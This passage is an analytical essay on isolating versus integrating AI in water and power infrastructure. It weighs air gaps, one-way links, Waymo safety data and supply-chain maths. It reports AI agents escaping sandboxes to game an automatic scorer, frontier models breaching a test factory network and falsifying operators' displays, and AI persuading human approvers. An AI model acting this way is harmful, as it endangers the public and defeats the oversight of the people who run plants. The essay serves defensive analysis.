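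The agents' most common reason for joining was to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could trick it. The Decoder reported an earlier account that they wanted to steal the solutions. Neither motive involves a wish to harm Hugging Face. An AI could likewise break into a water works simply because something stored there would help with its task, without aiming to hurt anyone.

OpenAI and the investigators had agreed that the inquiry would not assess how well the safeguards worked, so it doesn't show whether the sandboxes were strong or weak. They may have been unusually weak, but Anthropic has reported similar incidents, according to The Decoder, and METR has documented dozens more across the major AI companies. In October, US agencies led by CISA and the National Security Agency urged developers to harden their sandboxes. The guidance is voluntary, as *Federal agencies recommend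 cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (Johnson, 2026) points out, and a water company has little way to check whether developers have followed it.

### Disconnecting the plant

An air gap, meaning no network connection to the outside, is the strictest barrier a plant's owner can build. It prevents an intruder on the internet from sending commands to the controllers or seeing what they are doing.

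A one-way data link, or data diode, is usually an optical fibre with only a transmitter at the plant's end and only a receiver at the office end. Readings travel out as pulses of light, but no command can come back, whatever software runs on either side, because the hardware can't carry a signal in that direction. Ordinary network software requires the recipient to confirm each delivery, so engineers have to put a computer on each side to act as the other end of the connection. The link also prevents anyone in the office from adjusting a pump. A firewall is more convenient but much weaker, since somebody can edit its rules.

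Few plants are fully disconnected, mostly for practical reasons. A small water company may have one engineer on call for a dozen sites, who needs to change settings from home. Manufacturers service their machines remotely. A grid operator needs fresh readings from its substations every few seconds and has to send instructions back. AI adds to the pressure to connect, since the IEEE Computer Society describes freer movement of data among equipment, control systems and analytics as a prerequisite for AI agents in industry. A utility that opens its network to one AI also lowers the barrier against every other AI, including those it would not have chosen to let in.

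The connections can lead further than owners think. Mandiant, a security firm owned by Google, attacks industrial companies with their permission to find weaknesses. In one exercise, its staff started from the public internet and reached the system that controlled an organisation's smart electricity meters. Mandiant reports that common testing tools are often enough to reach critical process networks. If human testers can do this with common tools, there is no reason to expect the separation at such a plant to stop a capable AI.

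A real air gap is a much harder obstacle, but at least one has failed. Stuxnet, malicious software that security researchers found in 2010, reached the controllers of Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz, which had no connection to the internet. It changed the speed of the centrifuges while the operators' screens showed normal readings. The Institute for Science and International Security, an American research group, estimated that Iran had to replace about 1,000 centrifuges. Researchers and journalists widely attribute Stuxnet to the United States and Israel, though neither government has acknowledged it. An air gap blocks signals but not the people, computers and spare parts that every plant needs from outside.

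Stuxnet crossed an air gap, but as far as anyone knows, the operation took governments, years of preparation and detailed knowledge of one plant's equipment. Its makers also could not watch the software inside the plant and correct it. The case therefore proves less against air gaps than people often claim. A barrier that takes that much effort to cross is very valuable to a municipal water works, but whether it stays that valuable depends on how far AI reduces the effort.

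### What AI did to industrial test systems

The most direct evidence comes from Booz Allen Hamilton, an American defence contractor, which had some of the most advanced AI models attack a simulated factory network. *Frontier AI cleared every OT attack goal Booz Allen set* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes the testbed in Chantilly, Virginia. It had hundreds of office and industrial devices, including real controllers, a supervisory system, sensors, a motor drive and a robotic arm, arranged in the same layered zones as a working factory. The staff told the models which parts of the network to work within, but gave them no engineering documents or guidance on industrial equipment.

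The models met every objective across eight scenarios, from mapping the network to entering the systems that run production. In the last test, a model found the robotic arm, took control of it and moved it with a person's approval, which the rules required before any physical action. One run took just over 16 minutes to get from the first breach of the perimeter to the industrial control network. *AI Agents Navigate Unfamiliar OT Systems and Move Equipment in Minutes* (Townsend, 2026) gives the same figure.

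Firewalls, the divisions between zones and monitoring software slowed the models down or flagged unusual activity. One controller at first rejected a stop command, and in one run a setting on the equipment prevented a motor from being started remotely. But the models often switched methods or found another route. Pogorelec writes that a skilled engineer could have done most of what the models did, but that the models were faster. A single run combined work that used to take several specialists days. A night shift that checks its alerts once an hour would probably have learned of the 16-minute intrusion only after it was over.

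A model worked out that it could send real commands to the controllers while falsifying what the operators saw, much as Stuxnet had done. Having a person approve each action gives the plant very little protection if that person relies on a display the model can falsify.

Booz Allen had isolated the laboratory from the outside world, but the models began with a network connection to the testbed. The tests therefore measured how well software barriers hold once an AI can reach them, and no model had to cross an air gap. The score of eight out of eight counts objectives rather than attempts, so it is not a success rate.

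A laboratory also lacks much of what makes a working plant difficult to attack. Booz Allen's *Cyber-Physical Defense Operations* notes that working plants contain a variety of specialised equipment. They also have staff who may notice that a pump sounds wrong, many have mechanical limits on what the machinery can do, and some damage takes time, as when a tank overflows. However, many real plants are older and worse defended than a new testbed, and a real attacker would not wait for approval. The company also has a commercial interest, because it sells defences against AI attackers, including a product described by ExecutiveBiz that lures them towards decoys. That is a reason to be wary of the language it uses about the test, but not to dismiss the fact that the arm moved.

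The models succeeded by trial and error. When one model's change had no visible effect, it looked for the reason and corrected itself. The tests had no air gaps, but an air gap or a one-way link would take this feedback away. An AI on the office side of a data diode can watch the plant but cannot act on it. Software carried across an air gap can act on the plant, but it gets no help from outside. This advantage would shrink if capable models became small enough to run on the computers inside a plant, because an intruding AI could then observe and adapt on the spot.

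Sabin (2026), in *AI is getting better at hacking power, water systems*, reports on another study, which tested only planning. Frenos, a cybersecurity company, gave ten models information about possible targets and asked them to work out the steps to an objective. The nearly 17,000 tests included 2,520 attempts at a complete attack plan.

| Models | Share of attempts that produced a successful plan |
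|---|---|
| Three best performers | About 90% |
| Three others that Frenos placed at the frontier | 17.9% to 31.9% |
| Best foreign open-weight model | 36.2% |
| Best US open-weight model | 5.2% |

These percentages don't measure the chance of access in the three-factor calculation, because Frenos gave the models information that an intruder would first have to gather, and no model had to carry out its plan. Frenos also withheld the models' names, which makes the wide spread hard to interpret. The study does suggest that planning, which used to require specialists, no longer holds back the best models. The 36.2% is also worrying because anyone can download an open-weight model, and its developer can neither withdraw it nor watch what people do with it. Frenos used a fairly simple set-up to guide the models, and its co-founder Harry Thomas told Sabin that a more capable one could have improved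 their results.

Barriers held up better in earlier tests. Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) ranks models by what they did to a real office-style network, and concludes that a leading model can now carry out an entire intrusion by itself. But The Next Web's *A cheap piece of software erased Booz Allen's own AI threat ranking* reports that when the models started without a login, only one of the 18, Anthropic's Claude Mythos, broke in from outside and took over the network. The other 17 failed that test, though not necessarily at the point of entry, since all but one of the models got in unaided. With a stolen employee login, Mythos took administrator control on every attempt. The ranking is also unstable, because adding inexpensive software brought a model from near the bottom much closer to the leaders.

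Defenders can use the same abilities. Anthropic's *Experimenting with AI to defend critical infrastructure* describes how researchers at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, a US government laboratory, used Claude to emulate attacks on a detailed simulation of a water treatment plant. They wanted to find weaknesses before an attacker does, and using Claude saved them a great deal of time. *Frontier AI helps exploit flaws in tests using key industrial devices* (Jones, 2026) covers other tests, which showed that Claude could help hackers develop strategies against controllers that water utilities use. A utility benefits from finding a weakness only if it can fix it, and many cannot do so quickly because they are short of staff and money, and because upgrading a control system can interrupt the service.

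### Attacks on working plants

Attackers have also disrupted real plants. News reports often don't clearly distinguish the attacks that used AI from those with no reported use of AI.

| Case | Physical effect | Reported role of AI |
|---|---|---|
| Stuxnet at Natanz, found in 2010 | Damaged centrifuges | None |
| Russian attacks on Ukraine's grid, from 2015 | Power cuts | None |
| Intrusion into Mexican government networks, reported in May 2026 | None known | Mapped the networks and picked out a possible route to a water system |
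| Attacks on US water utilities, 2026 | Loss of pressure, flooding | Generated a script aimed at a device that figured in the attacks |
| Attack on a British power plant, 2026 | Four-day shutdown | None |

The Ukrainian case shows how far human attackers got without AI. Small Wars Journal (2026) describes how Sandworm, a Russian state hacking group, steadily improved over a decade at learning how a target works and manipulating it while hiding the effects. In the Mexican case, the attacker used commercial AI, mostly Claude. Dragos, the industrial security firm that reported the intrusion, found no evidence that the attacker reached the control systems.

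The American attacks are the closest thing so far to AI-assisted physical damage. *AI is supercharging hacks of everyday utilities* (Sabin, 2026) reports an August warning from US officials that hackers were using an AI-generated script against a type of device that had played a key role in the attacks. It is unclear how much of the damage the script accounts for. Pogorelec counts victims in at least seven states. Some towns advised residents to boil their water, but the disruption was limited. The shutdown in Britain did not affect the country's wider power supply.

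*The Offensive Frontier* lists further campaigns in which AI is said to have done most of the work, including the spying operation that Anthropic reported in autumn 2025 and an attack on several government organisations in an Asian country in August 2026. Both targeted computer networks rather than machinery. There is no public record of an AI reaching and damaging a plant on its own.

That record may reflect the attackers' limitations more than the strength of the barriers. Alspach (2026), in *How AI Is Transforming OT Security, Critical Infrastructure Threats*, explains that attacking industrial equipment has required expertise and effort that often deterred hackers. At many plants, the obscurity of the equipment has probably kept out more intruders than the firewall has. AI weakens this protection because a model can explain an unfamiliar controller to someone who has never seen one, so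 a utility may become easier to attack even if it changes nothing in its own systems.

### Agents that states might build as weapons

The hardest test of a barrier would be an AI built to break it. Dubber and Lazar call such systems military AI cyber agents, which plan and carry out cyber operations fully autonomously. They think states will build them and aim them at electricity, fuel and water, because threatening to cut these off is a powerful means of coercion. An agent could also retaliate automatically if an enemy destroyed its government or cut that government off from the network. This would appeal to smaller states that cannot afford nuclear weapons. Dubber and Lazar fear that these pressures will lead states to deploy such agents before fully testing them.

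They also worry more about losing control of software than of armed robots. A robot that goes wrong runs out of fuel and ammunition, so they compare the result to an industrial accident. Software needs neither and can copy itself. But it does need computers and electricity, and an agent that attacked power grids at random would eventually cut off its own supply.

When Dubber and Lazar wrote in 2025, there was no public evidence that anyone had deployed such an agent. They thought its weakest ability was deciding what to do once inside a network. The 2026 tests suggest that AI is now much better at this. Their political prediction is harder to judge. As they point out, nuclear-armed states have publicly indicated that they prefer to keep AI away from launch decisions. These states might be equally cautious about a weapon that could attack their own grid, or they might not, since nobody can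 verify whether a rival has built one.

Declining to buy AI does nothing to protect a utility from an agent like this. Dubber and Lazar propose three remedies. Two are jobs for governments, namely keeping the agents out of the hands of rogue actors and developing the means to disable them. The third, which concerns plant owners directly, is to invest in resilience and in analogue backups, meaning equipment that works without software. If staff can open a valve and run a pump by hand, an intruder who controls every computer in the building still can't stop them from supplying water.

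### Limits that no intelligence can escape

Tests on today's models cannot settle whether a barrier would hold against an AI much cleverer than the people who designed it. In *Can Humans Devise Practical Safeguards That Are Reliable*, Vermeer and Heitzenrater propose building safeguards on limits that cleverness cannot change, such as those of computation, information theory and the manipulation of physical things. They offer this as a hypothesis for engineers to test. In their example, Alice and Bob exchange a secret message while an AI called AIvan tries to read it. As AIvan grows more capable, they add layers of protection, ending with a one-time pad.

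A one-time pad is a random key, as long as the message, that Alice and Bob share beforehand and use only once. Suppose the message is a single digit. Alice adds the key, a random digit, drops any carried ten, and sends the result. If AIvan intercepts a 7, the message may have been 7 with a key of 0, 6 with a key of 1, and so on through all ten digits. Every key was equally likely, so AIvan learns nothing new about the message from the 7, however intelligent it is.

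Computational limits are less certain. Most everyday ciphers depend on the assumption that certain mathematical problems take impossibly long to solve. Nobody has proved this, and a better mathematician, whether human or AI, might find a faster method. Physical limits are the most useful to a plant, because no program can send light down a fibre from an end that has no light source, or turn a valve that has no motor.

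Vermeer and Heitzenrater argue that each layer of defence uses up an attacker's time, computing power or energy and makes discovery more likely, which gives people time to respond. They do not claim that the defence would be perfect. They treat people as another way in, since an AI might persuade or deceive someone with access, but they argue that persuasion is never certain to work and that requiring several people to agree makes it harder.

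An AI's chance of getting a dangerous action approved depends heavily on whether its failed attempts are discovered. Suppose four employees must approve the action, and the AI has a 30% chance of persuading any one of them. If they judge independently, its chance of persuading all four is 0.3⁴, or about 0.8%. With a hundred attempts, it would have a more than even chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.992¹⁰⁰). But if each failed attempt has a 50% chance of making someone raise the alarm and prevent further attempts, its overall chance falls below 2%. Both results assume that the employees' errors are independent. If all four rely on the same falsified screen, requiring four approvals may give little more protection than requiring one.

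One objection to the proposal is that these safeguards cover too little. A one-time pad keeps a message secret, but a city also has chemical stores, hospitals, food warehouses and a growing number of driverless cars, and it is hard to imagine a chain of careful people around each of them. An AI shut out of every waterworks could turn to another target. Putting the safeguards in place would also require governments to believe in the danger, and it would take years, during which AI would keep improving.

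Another reply is that people have already defeated many of these safeguards, so a superintelligence surely could. Stuxnet is the standard example, and people with legitimate access remain a way around any cipher or locked room. Such barriers can therefore fail, but Vermeer and Heitzenrater deny that they fail with little effort or unnoticed, and these examples don't establish that they do. Their case is weakest where a single breach could cause an irreversible catastrophe, because having time to respond wouldn't help afterwards.

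The complaint about coverage is a fair criticism of a plan to protect the whole world. It matters less to the owner of one plant, who has only a few events to prevent and can put physical limits on most of them.

### Which kinds of separation deserve trust

A plant's owner can judge any barrier by asking whether it would still work if an intruder controlled every computer in the building. Firewalls, passwords and an instruction to the AI to keep away fail this test. A dosing pump that physically cannot deliver a dangerous amount passes, as does a relay with no software. A data diode passes as a barrier to commands from outside, but it does not stop an intruder who is already inside.

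The barriers that fail are still useful. Seventeen of the eighteen models in Booz Allen's earlier ranking failed to break in and take over the network without a login, and in Chantilly the software defences caused delays and triggered warnings. But these barriers delay an intruder by minutes or hours, which helps a utility only if an alarm goes off and a person or an automatic device cuts the connection before the intruder reaches the pumps. Sandboxes at AI companies deserve the least weight in a utility's plans, because some have failed recently and none can restrain a model that somebody else has downloaded.

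Human approval falls somewhere in between. It is a real barrier if the approvers have a source of information that the AI cannot alter, such as a mechanical gauge on the pipe or a colleague standing next to the tank. It is almost no barrier if everything they know comes through a network the AI can alter.

Full disconnection still gives the best protection against a remote attacker, and it is probably justified at the few installations where one wrong command could kill many people. At an ordinary water works or substation, the evidence favours a less sweeping approach: sending readings out through a one-way link, and using physical limits and manual controls to guard the few functions that could do serious harm. A plant with these protections can withstand a more capable model than its operators expected, unlike a plant that has only a firewall and a policy of not buying AI.

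## The argument for integrating AI under human control

Advocates of integration usually accept that AI can fail. Their case for integration has four premises. First, AI offers large benefits, which it can deliver only with real access to the physical system. Second, pumps, power lines and the people who look after them fail without AI too, so isolation also harms people. Third, limits and human oversight can keep the added risk small. Fourth, a ban would lead people to hide their use of AI, or leave defenders weaker than attackers who ignore the ban. This last premise would count against a ban even if the benefits of AI were modest.

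### What operators have saved

Cooling offers better evidence of AI's benefits than general statements do, because engineers have let learning systems run cooling machinery for years and a meter records how much electricity it uses. Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026), in *Load-Bearing*, a paper for the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, write that AI is becoming essential to managing the energy grid and keeping transport safe. Their statement describes adoption, which doesn't establish a benefit because a company can adopt a tool that saves it nothing.

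In 2016 Google and its AI laboratory DeepMind reported that a neural network's recommendations had cut the energy used to cool Google's data centres by 40%. Critics later faulted the claim for its lack of peer review and reproducibility, according to *Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* (2026). At first the AI only gave advice, and operators vetted and carried out each recommendation themselves. Gamble and Gao (2018) explain why this changed in *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control*. The operators had learned some useful things from the system, such as spreading the cooling load over more equipment, but following its advice took too much effort and supervision. They wanted to know whether they could have the savings without the manual work.

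Google then gave the AI control, with several checks between its choices and the machinery. Every five minutes, the system takes a snapshot from thousands of sensors and sends it to neural networks in the cloud, which predict how much energy different combinations of settings would use. The AI discards actions in which it has low confidence and actions that would break safety limits the operators wrote, then picks the remaining action that would use the least energy. The data centre's own control system checks the chosen settings against a separate set of limits before applying them. If the AI breaks a limit anyway, the plant switches automatically to a neutral state. Operators can also end AI control at any time, and the ordinary control rules take over.

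The on-site check is the most valuable of these for a utility, provided the AI cannot change the local limits. It does not stop a bad setting that falls within those limits.

Gamble and Gao reported savings of around 30%, up from 12% when autonomous control began nine months earlier. These are the company's own figures, and they compare the plants with their own past, so they may include other improvements from the same period. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) gives more weight to live A/B tests in two commercial buildings, in which Luo and colleagues (2022) compared learned control with conventional control. Their system chose a dozen setpoints and switched equipment on and off, and it saved about 9% in one building and 13% in the other. In 2025 another team reported savings of 14% to 21% in a working data centre. For cooling, savings of about 10% to 20% are therefore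 more believable than 40%. Space cooling uses about a tenth of the world's electricity, so a 10% saving everywhere would still cut world demand by about 1%.

Chillers are an unusually forgiving place to try AI control. A single meter can measure success, one company owns the equipment and pays the bill, and a bad decision usually makes a room too warm before it hurts anybody. A water utility has to keep the water safe, which no single meter can measure, and its customers bear the consequences of a mistake.

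It is also unclear how much of the benefit depends on giving AI control. Google claimed savings of 40% when its AI could only recommend actions and 30% when it was in control, but it measured the two differently, so the figures don't show what control added. Some valuable uses need no control. In 2019 Google reported that a DeepMind model had raised the value of its wind power by roughly 20%. The model forecast output 36 hours ahead, without controlling any turbines, so that the wind farms could promise deliveries to the grid a day in advance. Google compared this with making no such promises, which is a weak baseline.

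However, a forecast's value depends on how people use it. *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* (2026), a review, finds that researchers rarely connect a model's accuracy to the energy it saves. Grid operators should be similarly careful with accuracy figures from vendors. The 45% gain in development efficiency at KUKA is closer to a practical result, but the figure comes from the tool's developers and concerns engineers' time, not the performance of a running factory.

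The argument's premise about benefits is partly true. Direct control by AI seems worthwhile when useful decisions come too often for people to carry them out, as with cooling settings that change every five minutes. When a decision is made only once a day or once a season, an operator can probably get most of the benefit from an AI that only reads exported data.

### A supply-chain gain that may not need AI

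Advocates of integration also often cite supply chains, because better ordering saves money at every link. A standard result in operations research shows how much a company could gain, and how much of that gain it could get without AI.

Executives at Procter & Gamble noticed that families bought Pampers nappies at a fairly constant rate while orders from wholesalers swung widely. They called this the bullwhip effect. Chen, Drezner and colleagues (2000), in *Quantifying the Bullwhip Effect in a Simple Supply Chain*, worked out how large it must be for a shop that forecasts demand by averaging recent sales:

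variance of orders ÷ variance of demand ≥ 1 + 2L/p + 2L²/p²

Here L is the lead time, the number of weeks an order takes to arrive, and p is the number of past weeks in the average.

Suppose a shop has sold 100 crates a week for a month and then sells 120. It aims to hold enough stock to cover a lead time of two weeks, based on its average sales over the last four weeks. The average rises from 100 to 105, so the target stock rises from 200 crates to 210. The shop orders 130 crates, 120 to replace what it sold and 10 to reach the new target, so its orders rise by 30 although its sales rose by only 20.

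In general, each order equals (1 + L/p) times the latest week's demand, minus L/p times demand in the week that just dropped out of the average. If demand is independent from week to week, the variance of the order is [(1 + L/p)² + (L/p)²] times the variance of demand, which multiplies out to the formula. With L = 2 and p = 4, the multiplier is 1.5² + 0.5² = 2.5.

*The Bullwhip Effect*, a book chapter by Chen, Drezner and colleagues on the same work, spells out the derivation's assumptions. The lead time is fixed, the shop orders up to a recalculated target every week, and it can return unwanted stock at no cost. Average demand stays constant, and one week's sales don't help predict the next week's. (If high weeks tend to follow high weeks, the effect is smaller.) The formula is exact if the target is the forecast multiplied by the lead time. If the shop adds safety stock that depends on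 its recent forecast errors, orders may vary more than the formula gives.

In a chain of three such stages, for example a shop, a wholesaler and a factory, each stage multiplies the variance it receives if it sees only its neighbour's orders. The variance of the factory's orders is then at least 2.5³ ≈ 15.6 times that of customers' demand. If all three see what customers buy and forecast from that, the lead times add up instead, so L becomes 6 and the minimum ratio is 1 + 12/4 + 72/16 = 8.5. Sharing sales data nearly halves the minimum variance but does not eliminate the bullwhip effect.

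The same formulas show what other changes would do.

| Arrangement | One stage | Three stages, each seeing only its neighbour's orders | Three stages, all seeing final demand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-week lead time, four-week average | 2.5 | 15.6 | 8.5 |
| Average over eight weeks instead | 1.6 | 4.3 | 3.6 |
| Lead time of one week instead | 1.6 | 4.3 | 3.6 |
| Both changes | 1.3 | 2.1 | 2.0 |

Averaging over eight weeks reduces the bullwhip more than sharing sales data does here, and it takes only a spreadsheet edit, while sharing takes a data feed and an agreement between companies. But with the longer average, the shop reacts more slowly when demand really changes. Long lead times make the choice of averaging period much more important, because the last term grows with the square of L. *Deepbullwhip* (2026) gives this as the main reason the bullwhip is so strong in chip supply chains,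 where a factory may take 12 weeks or more to deliver. With a 12-week lead time and a four-week average, a single stage multiplies the variance by 25. A 24-week average would reduce that to 2.5.

So a company doesn't need AI to get the gains in the table. AI might still do better than any fixed rule, for instance by noticing that a strike or a promotion is about to change demand. *Reliability and Effectiveness of Autonomous AI Agents in Supply Chain Management* (Long, Simchi-Levi and colleagues, 2026) tested language models on the Beer Game, a classroom simulation in which a retailer, wholesaler, distributor and factory each decide how much to order every week. In the best set-up, the AI agents' costs were up to 80% lower than those of teams drawn from more than 100 students. Earlier research suggests that experienced managers play about as well as students, so the students were a reasonable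 comparison. But people are known to play this game badly, so a company deciding whether to buy AI should also compare it with a good ordering rule.

Part of the improvement came from ordinary measures. Showing the agents current customer demand cut costs by 7% to 38%, depending on the model, and a spending cap cut them by 3% to 41%.

The agents were also erratic. Long and colleagues ran the game 30 times with identical demand and instructions, and the best model's most expensive run cost 1.8 times its average. For GPT-5 mini, it was 2.2 times. Differences between runs grew from the retailer up to the factory and from week to week. A spreadsheet following a fixed rule would have placed the same orders in every run. Further training made the agents steadier, and newer models may be steadier still, but using AI added a source of variation to the supply chain.

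### The harm that isolation leaves in place

In May 2000, bacteria from farm manure got into a well that supplied Walkerton, a small town in Ontario. Seven people died and about 2,300 fell ill. The public inquiry found that the operators had for years added too little chlorine and logged false readings. Failures like these are a reason someone might want AI to do that job, and a rule that kept capable AI out of waterworks might lead to deaths that nobody would attribute to the rule.

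But the same inquiry found that continuous chlorine and turbidity monitors would have prevented the outbreak. Utilities could buy these monitors in 2000, and they contained no AI, so a town that still lacks a chlorine alarm should buy one before it adds AI. Isolating AI harms people only where AI would prevent failures that ordinary equipment and better staffing would not, or would prevent them much more cheaply.

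Driving is a better test, because no simple monitor can do a driver's job. Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent, has the largest published record of an AI acting physically among the public. Its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026.

| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human benchmark | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% fewer |
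| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% fewer |

Waymo counts crashes regardless of fault and adjusts the human benchmark for where its cars drive. The improvement is greatest at intersections, where its cars had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles against an expected 404. The company also raises the human rate for crashes causing any injury, to allow for the estimated 32% of injury crashes that are not reported to the police. That correction is reasonable, but even without it, Waymo's rate would be 74% lower than the human rate, which would fall from 3.77 to about 2.56 (3.77 × 0.68).

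The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research body funded by insurers, made its own comparison from crash reports filed between 2021 and 2024. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports 81% fewer injury crashes per mile over about 50 million driverless miles, and 68% fewer crashes of the kind people would normally report to the police. The second figure ranged from a 76% reduction in Phoenix to a 4% increase in Austin, where the sample was small. Because the two studies agree, the result is hard to dismiss as company publicity, although the institute had to rely on Waymo for the mileage.

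Waymo's human benchmark leaves out freeways, where its cars kept driving into construction zones and closed lanes, a mistake most people avoid. On 18 May 2026 some drove into active construction zones. Waymo restricted its operations, made corrections and in June recalled thousands of cars. CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones* describes multiple incidents before the recall in which cars drove past ramp-closure signs. Waymo's cars had eight more incidents in closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November. On 9 November three cars entered a construction closure on Highway 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco, and the next day another tried to get past police who were holding back traffic on Highway 280.

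California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from the state's freeways from 11 November, citing an "imminent hazard to public safety". The order lasts until Waymo shows that it has corrected the problem, according to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*. Waymo then paused freeway rides in its other markets, the second halt of the year by Potter's count in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. It also issued two recalls, each covering all 4,488 of its cars, one over closed freeway lanes and the other over cars that failed to stay stopped when police signalled by hand. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that Waymo had already fixed one of the problems with software when it filed the recalls, but that the other still had no remedy at the end of November. Waymo says that none of the closed-lane incidents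 involved a collision or an injury.

### What a robotaxi's record says about a water works

Some of this applies to infrastructure. A system with a very good average record can still fail seriously and repeatedly in an uncommon situation, and the first correction may not work. A plant's equivalent of a construction zone might be a day when a contractor has bypassed half the valves. Every car in the fleet had to be recalled because the cars run the same software, as would the controllers that one vendor had sold to hundreds of towns. California's response is a useful model. The state withdrew the cars' access to freeways but left them on city streets, and a regulator could similarly take away an AI's control of one setpoint without removing the AI from the plant.

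This statistical approach works poorly for water works and power stations, because disasters there are far rarer than car crashes. Over the same distance, human drivers would have had about 1,020 injury crashes, which is enough for a comparison. To be 95% confident that an AI causes a disaster less than once in 1,000 plant-years, a regulator would need about 3,000 plant-years without one, because (1 − 1/1,000)³⁰⁰⁰ is about 5%. Three thousand plants could accumulate that in a year. But if they all ran the same model, they would share its faults, so a year without a disaster would be much weaker evidence than 3,000 independent tests.

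A car crash also hurts only a few people, so the average rate captures most of what matters. Suppose AI at a country's water works would save five lives a year by preventing everyday mistakes, but brought a 1-in-1,000 annual chance of a shared failure that killed 10,000. The expected loss would be ten lives a year, twice the saving. If the chance were 1 in 10,000, the expected loss would be one life a year and integration would come out ahead. A regulator could not tell from a few years of good service which probability was right. Isolation may well lead to deaths that AI would have prevented, but counting them doesn't settle whether to integrate while the probability of the rare disaster is unknown.

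A driverless car also has the advantage that it can usually pull over. Stopping isn't always safe, especially on a freeway, but the passenger can get another ride. Because a town can't replace its water supply the same day, its water plant needs a way to keep pumping when the AI stops.

The institute complains that American companies must report robotaxi crashes but not miles driven. Only Waymo volunteers its driverless mileage, so nobody can calculate the other companies' crash rates. Utility regulators would have the same problem if they collected reports of AI incidents at water works but not the hours AI had been in control.

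### Keeping the added risk small

*LC-Opt* (2025), a benchmark for the liquid cooling of supercomputers, describes a sensible way for engineers to introduce an untested controller in stages. Developers train the AI in a simulation, add limits on temperature and power, and then test it with real hardware. Next they run it in shadow mode at a working data centre. The AI makes decisions from live readings, but the software only logs these decisions and compares them with the existing controls' decisions. The AI begins to run the cooling, in phases, only after this step.

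Shadow mode costs little and carries almost no risk, and any utility considering an AI controller should ask for it. But the plant never acts on the AI's decisions, so the test can't show how the AI would handle their consequences. In the Beer Game, small differences in early orders changed stock levels and led to larger differences later. A shadow-mode log would not show that kind of drift, because each decision in it starts from a state that the old controls produced.

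Hard limits help after the AI takes over. In the Beer Game, the spending cap reduced variation between the least stable model's runs from 46% of the average cost to 37%, a worthwhile improvement that still left a lot of variation. Long and colleagues also asked the same model for each order 10 times, and then 100 times, and took the most common answer, but the erratic runs continued. They concluded that the model lacked a sound ordering policy, so asking again mostly reproduced the same bad reasoning. This finding is relevant to utilities that plan to have an AI check its own work.

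The main weakness of this premise is that a limit only blocks dangers that somebody foresaw and that a device can detect. A maximum dosing concentration is a good limit because a sensor and a relay can enforce it without any other information. A rule to stay out of closed lanes is harder to enforce, because the cars failed to recognise that lanes were closed. For the time being, the narrowest limit California and Waymo could find to enforce was keeping the cars off freeways altogether. Power grids have both kinds of danger. A protective relay can disconnect an overloaded line. But whether a switching action leaves a region one fault away from a blackout depends on the state of the whole network, so a device that checks for this needs a model of the network nearly as good as the AI's.

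Limits also cost money, and companies tend to relax them. Gamble and Gao write that Google confined its AI to a narrow operating range, giving up some savings for safety, and planned to widen the range as the technology matured. That plan may have been entirely justified, but widening the range makes earlier risk assessments out of date. Human oversight is another safeguard, but it is weaker than it looks because people who supervise a reliable machine tend to stop paying attention.

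The premise is convincing for a process whose dangers can be tracked with a few measurements, such as chlorine dose or tank level. It becomes much less convincing as the AI's task requires more judgement that no simple device can check.

### What a ban would do

If a utility forbids AI, an engineer who meets an unfamiliar fault code at night may still ask a public chatbot, and probably won't report having done so. Thapa and colleagues list troubleshooting, writing code, analysing incidents and even supporting operating decisions among the possible uses of shadow AI in critical infrastructure. Such use bypasses security review and leaves no record, so if the advice is wrong, investigators may never learn where it came from. Thapa and colleagues also think operators are adopting AI faster than anyone is learning to assure its safety, which leaves room for undocumented use even where AI isn't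 banned.

It is difficult to know how much hidden use a ban would add, because people who conceal a tool don't report it in surveys. The argument also supports less integration than its advocates want. The engineer wants the fault code explained and doesn't need an AI that controls the pumps. An approved assistant from the utility that could read manuals and old fault reports, but couldn't reach the equipment, would remove most of the temptation to use a hidden one. Shadow AI is therefore a good reason to allow AI that gives advice, with records and review, but not to let it control anything.

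The claim about defenders is stronger, because staff who read alerts by hand will often be too slow to stop intrusions like the 16-minute one in Booz Allen's tests. In *Critical infrastructure is racing to adopt AI. Why visibility must come first*, Lee (2026) describes how the group behind the Ukrainian blackouts of 2015 and 2016 attacked Poland's distributed energy resources, including systems that manage renewable power, in December 2025. Lee, the chief executive of the industrial security firm Dragos, calls it the first major coordinated cyberattack of its kind.

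Lee's evidence, however, supports better monitoring, not AI in particular. Industrial companies with comprehensive monitoring of their OT detected and contained ransomware in five days on average, compared with 42 days across the industry. Dragos sells such monitoring, and companies that buy it are probably better run in other ways, so the monitoring may not explain the whole difference. Lee also warns that AI in the control loop makes a plant harder to understand after something goes wrong. Operators are now using AI to optimise the kind of energy systems that were attacked in Poland, which adds complexity to systems that attackers already target.

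Most defensive AI doesn't need authority over machinery. It can look for intruders in copies of network traffic sent out of the plant through a one-way link. Stopping an intruder within minutes does take some power to act, but that power can be limited to cutting the plant's outside connections. Even this is risky, because a false alarm, or an attacker who knows how to cause one, could isolate the plant at a bad moment. Staff have to be able to run the plant without those connections until they restore them.

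Defenders would thus keep most of what they need under a ban on AI that controls equipment, but not under a ban on all AI. It is unclear whether either ban would last. Pendleton and colleagues recall that utilities began connecting their systems to the internet in the 1990s and have struggled with cyber threats ever since. They see the same pattern in the adoption of AI and want operators to build in resilience now, before changing course becomes too expensive.

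## What AI systems need from supply chains run by people

AI runs on electricity that people generate, on chips that people make and in buildings that people repair, whether or not a utility uses AI in its own plant. Some writers find this reassuring. Samuel Butler, who imagined machines evolving past their makers in his 1872 novel *Erewhon*, suggested that machines might treat people kindly because they would depend on us. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026) takes up this idea.

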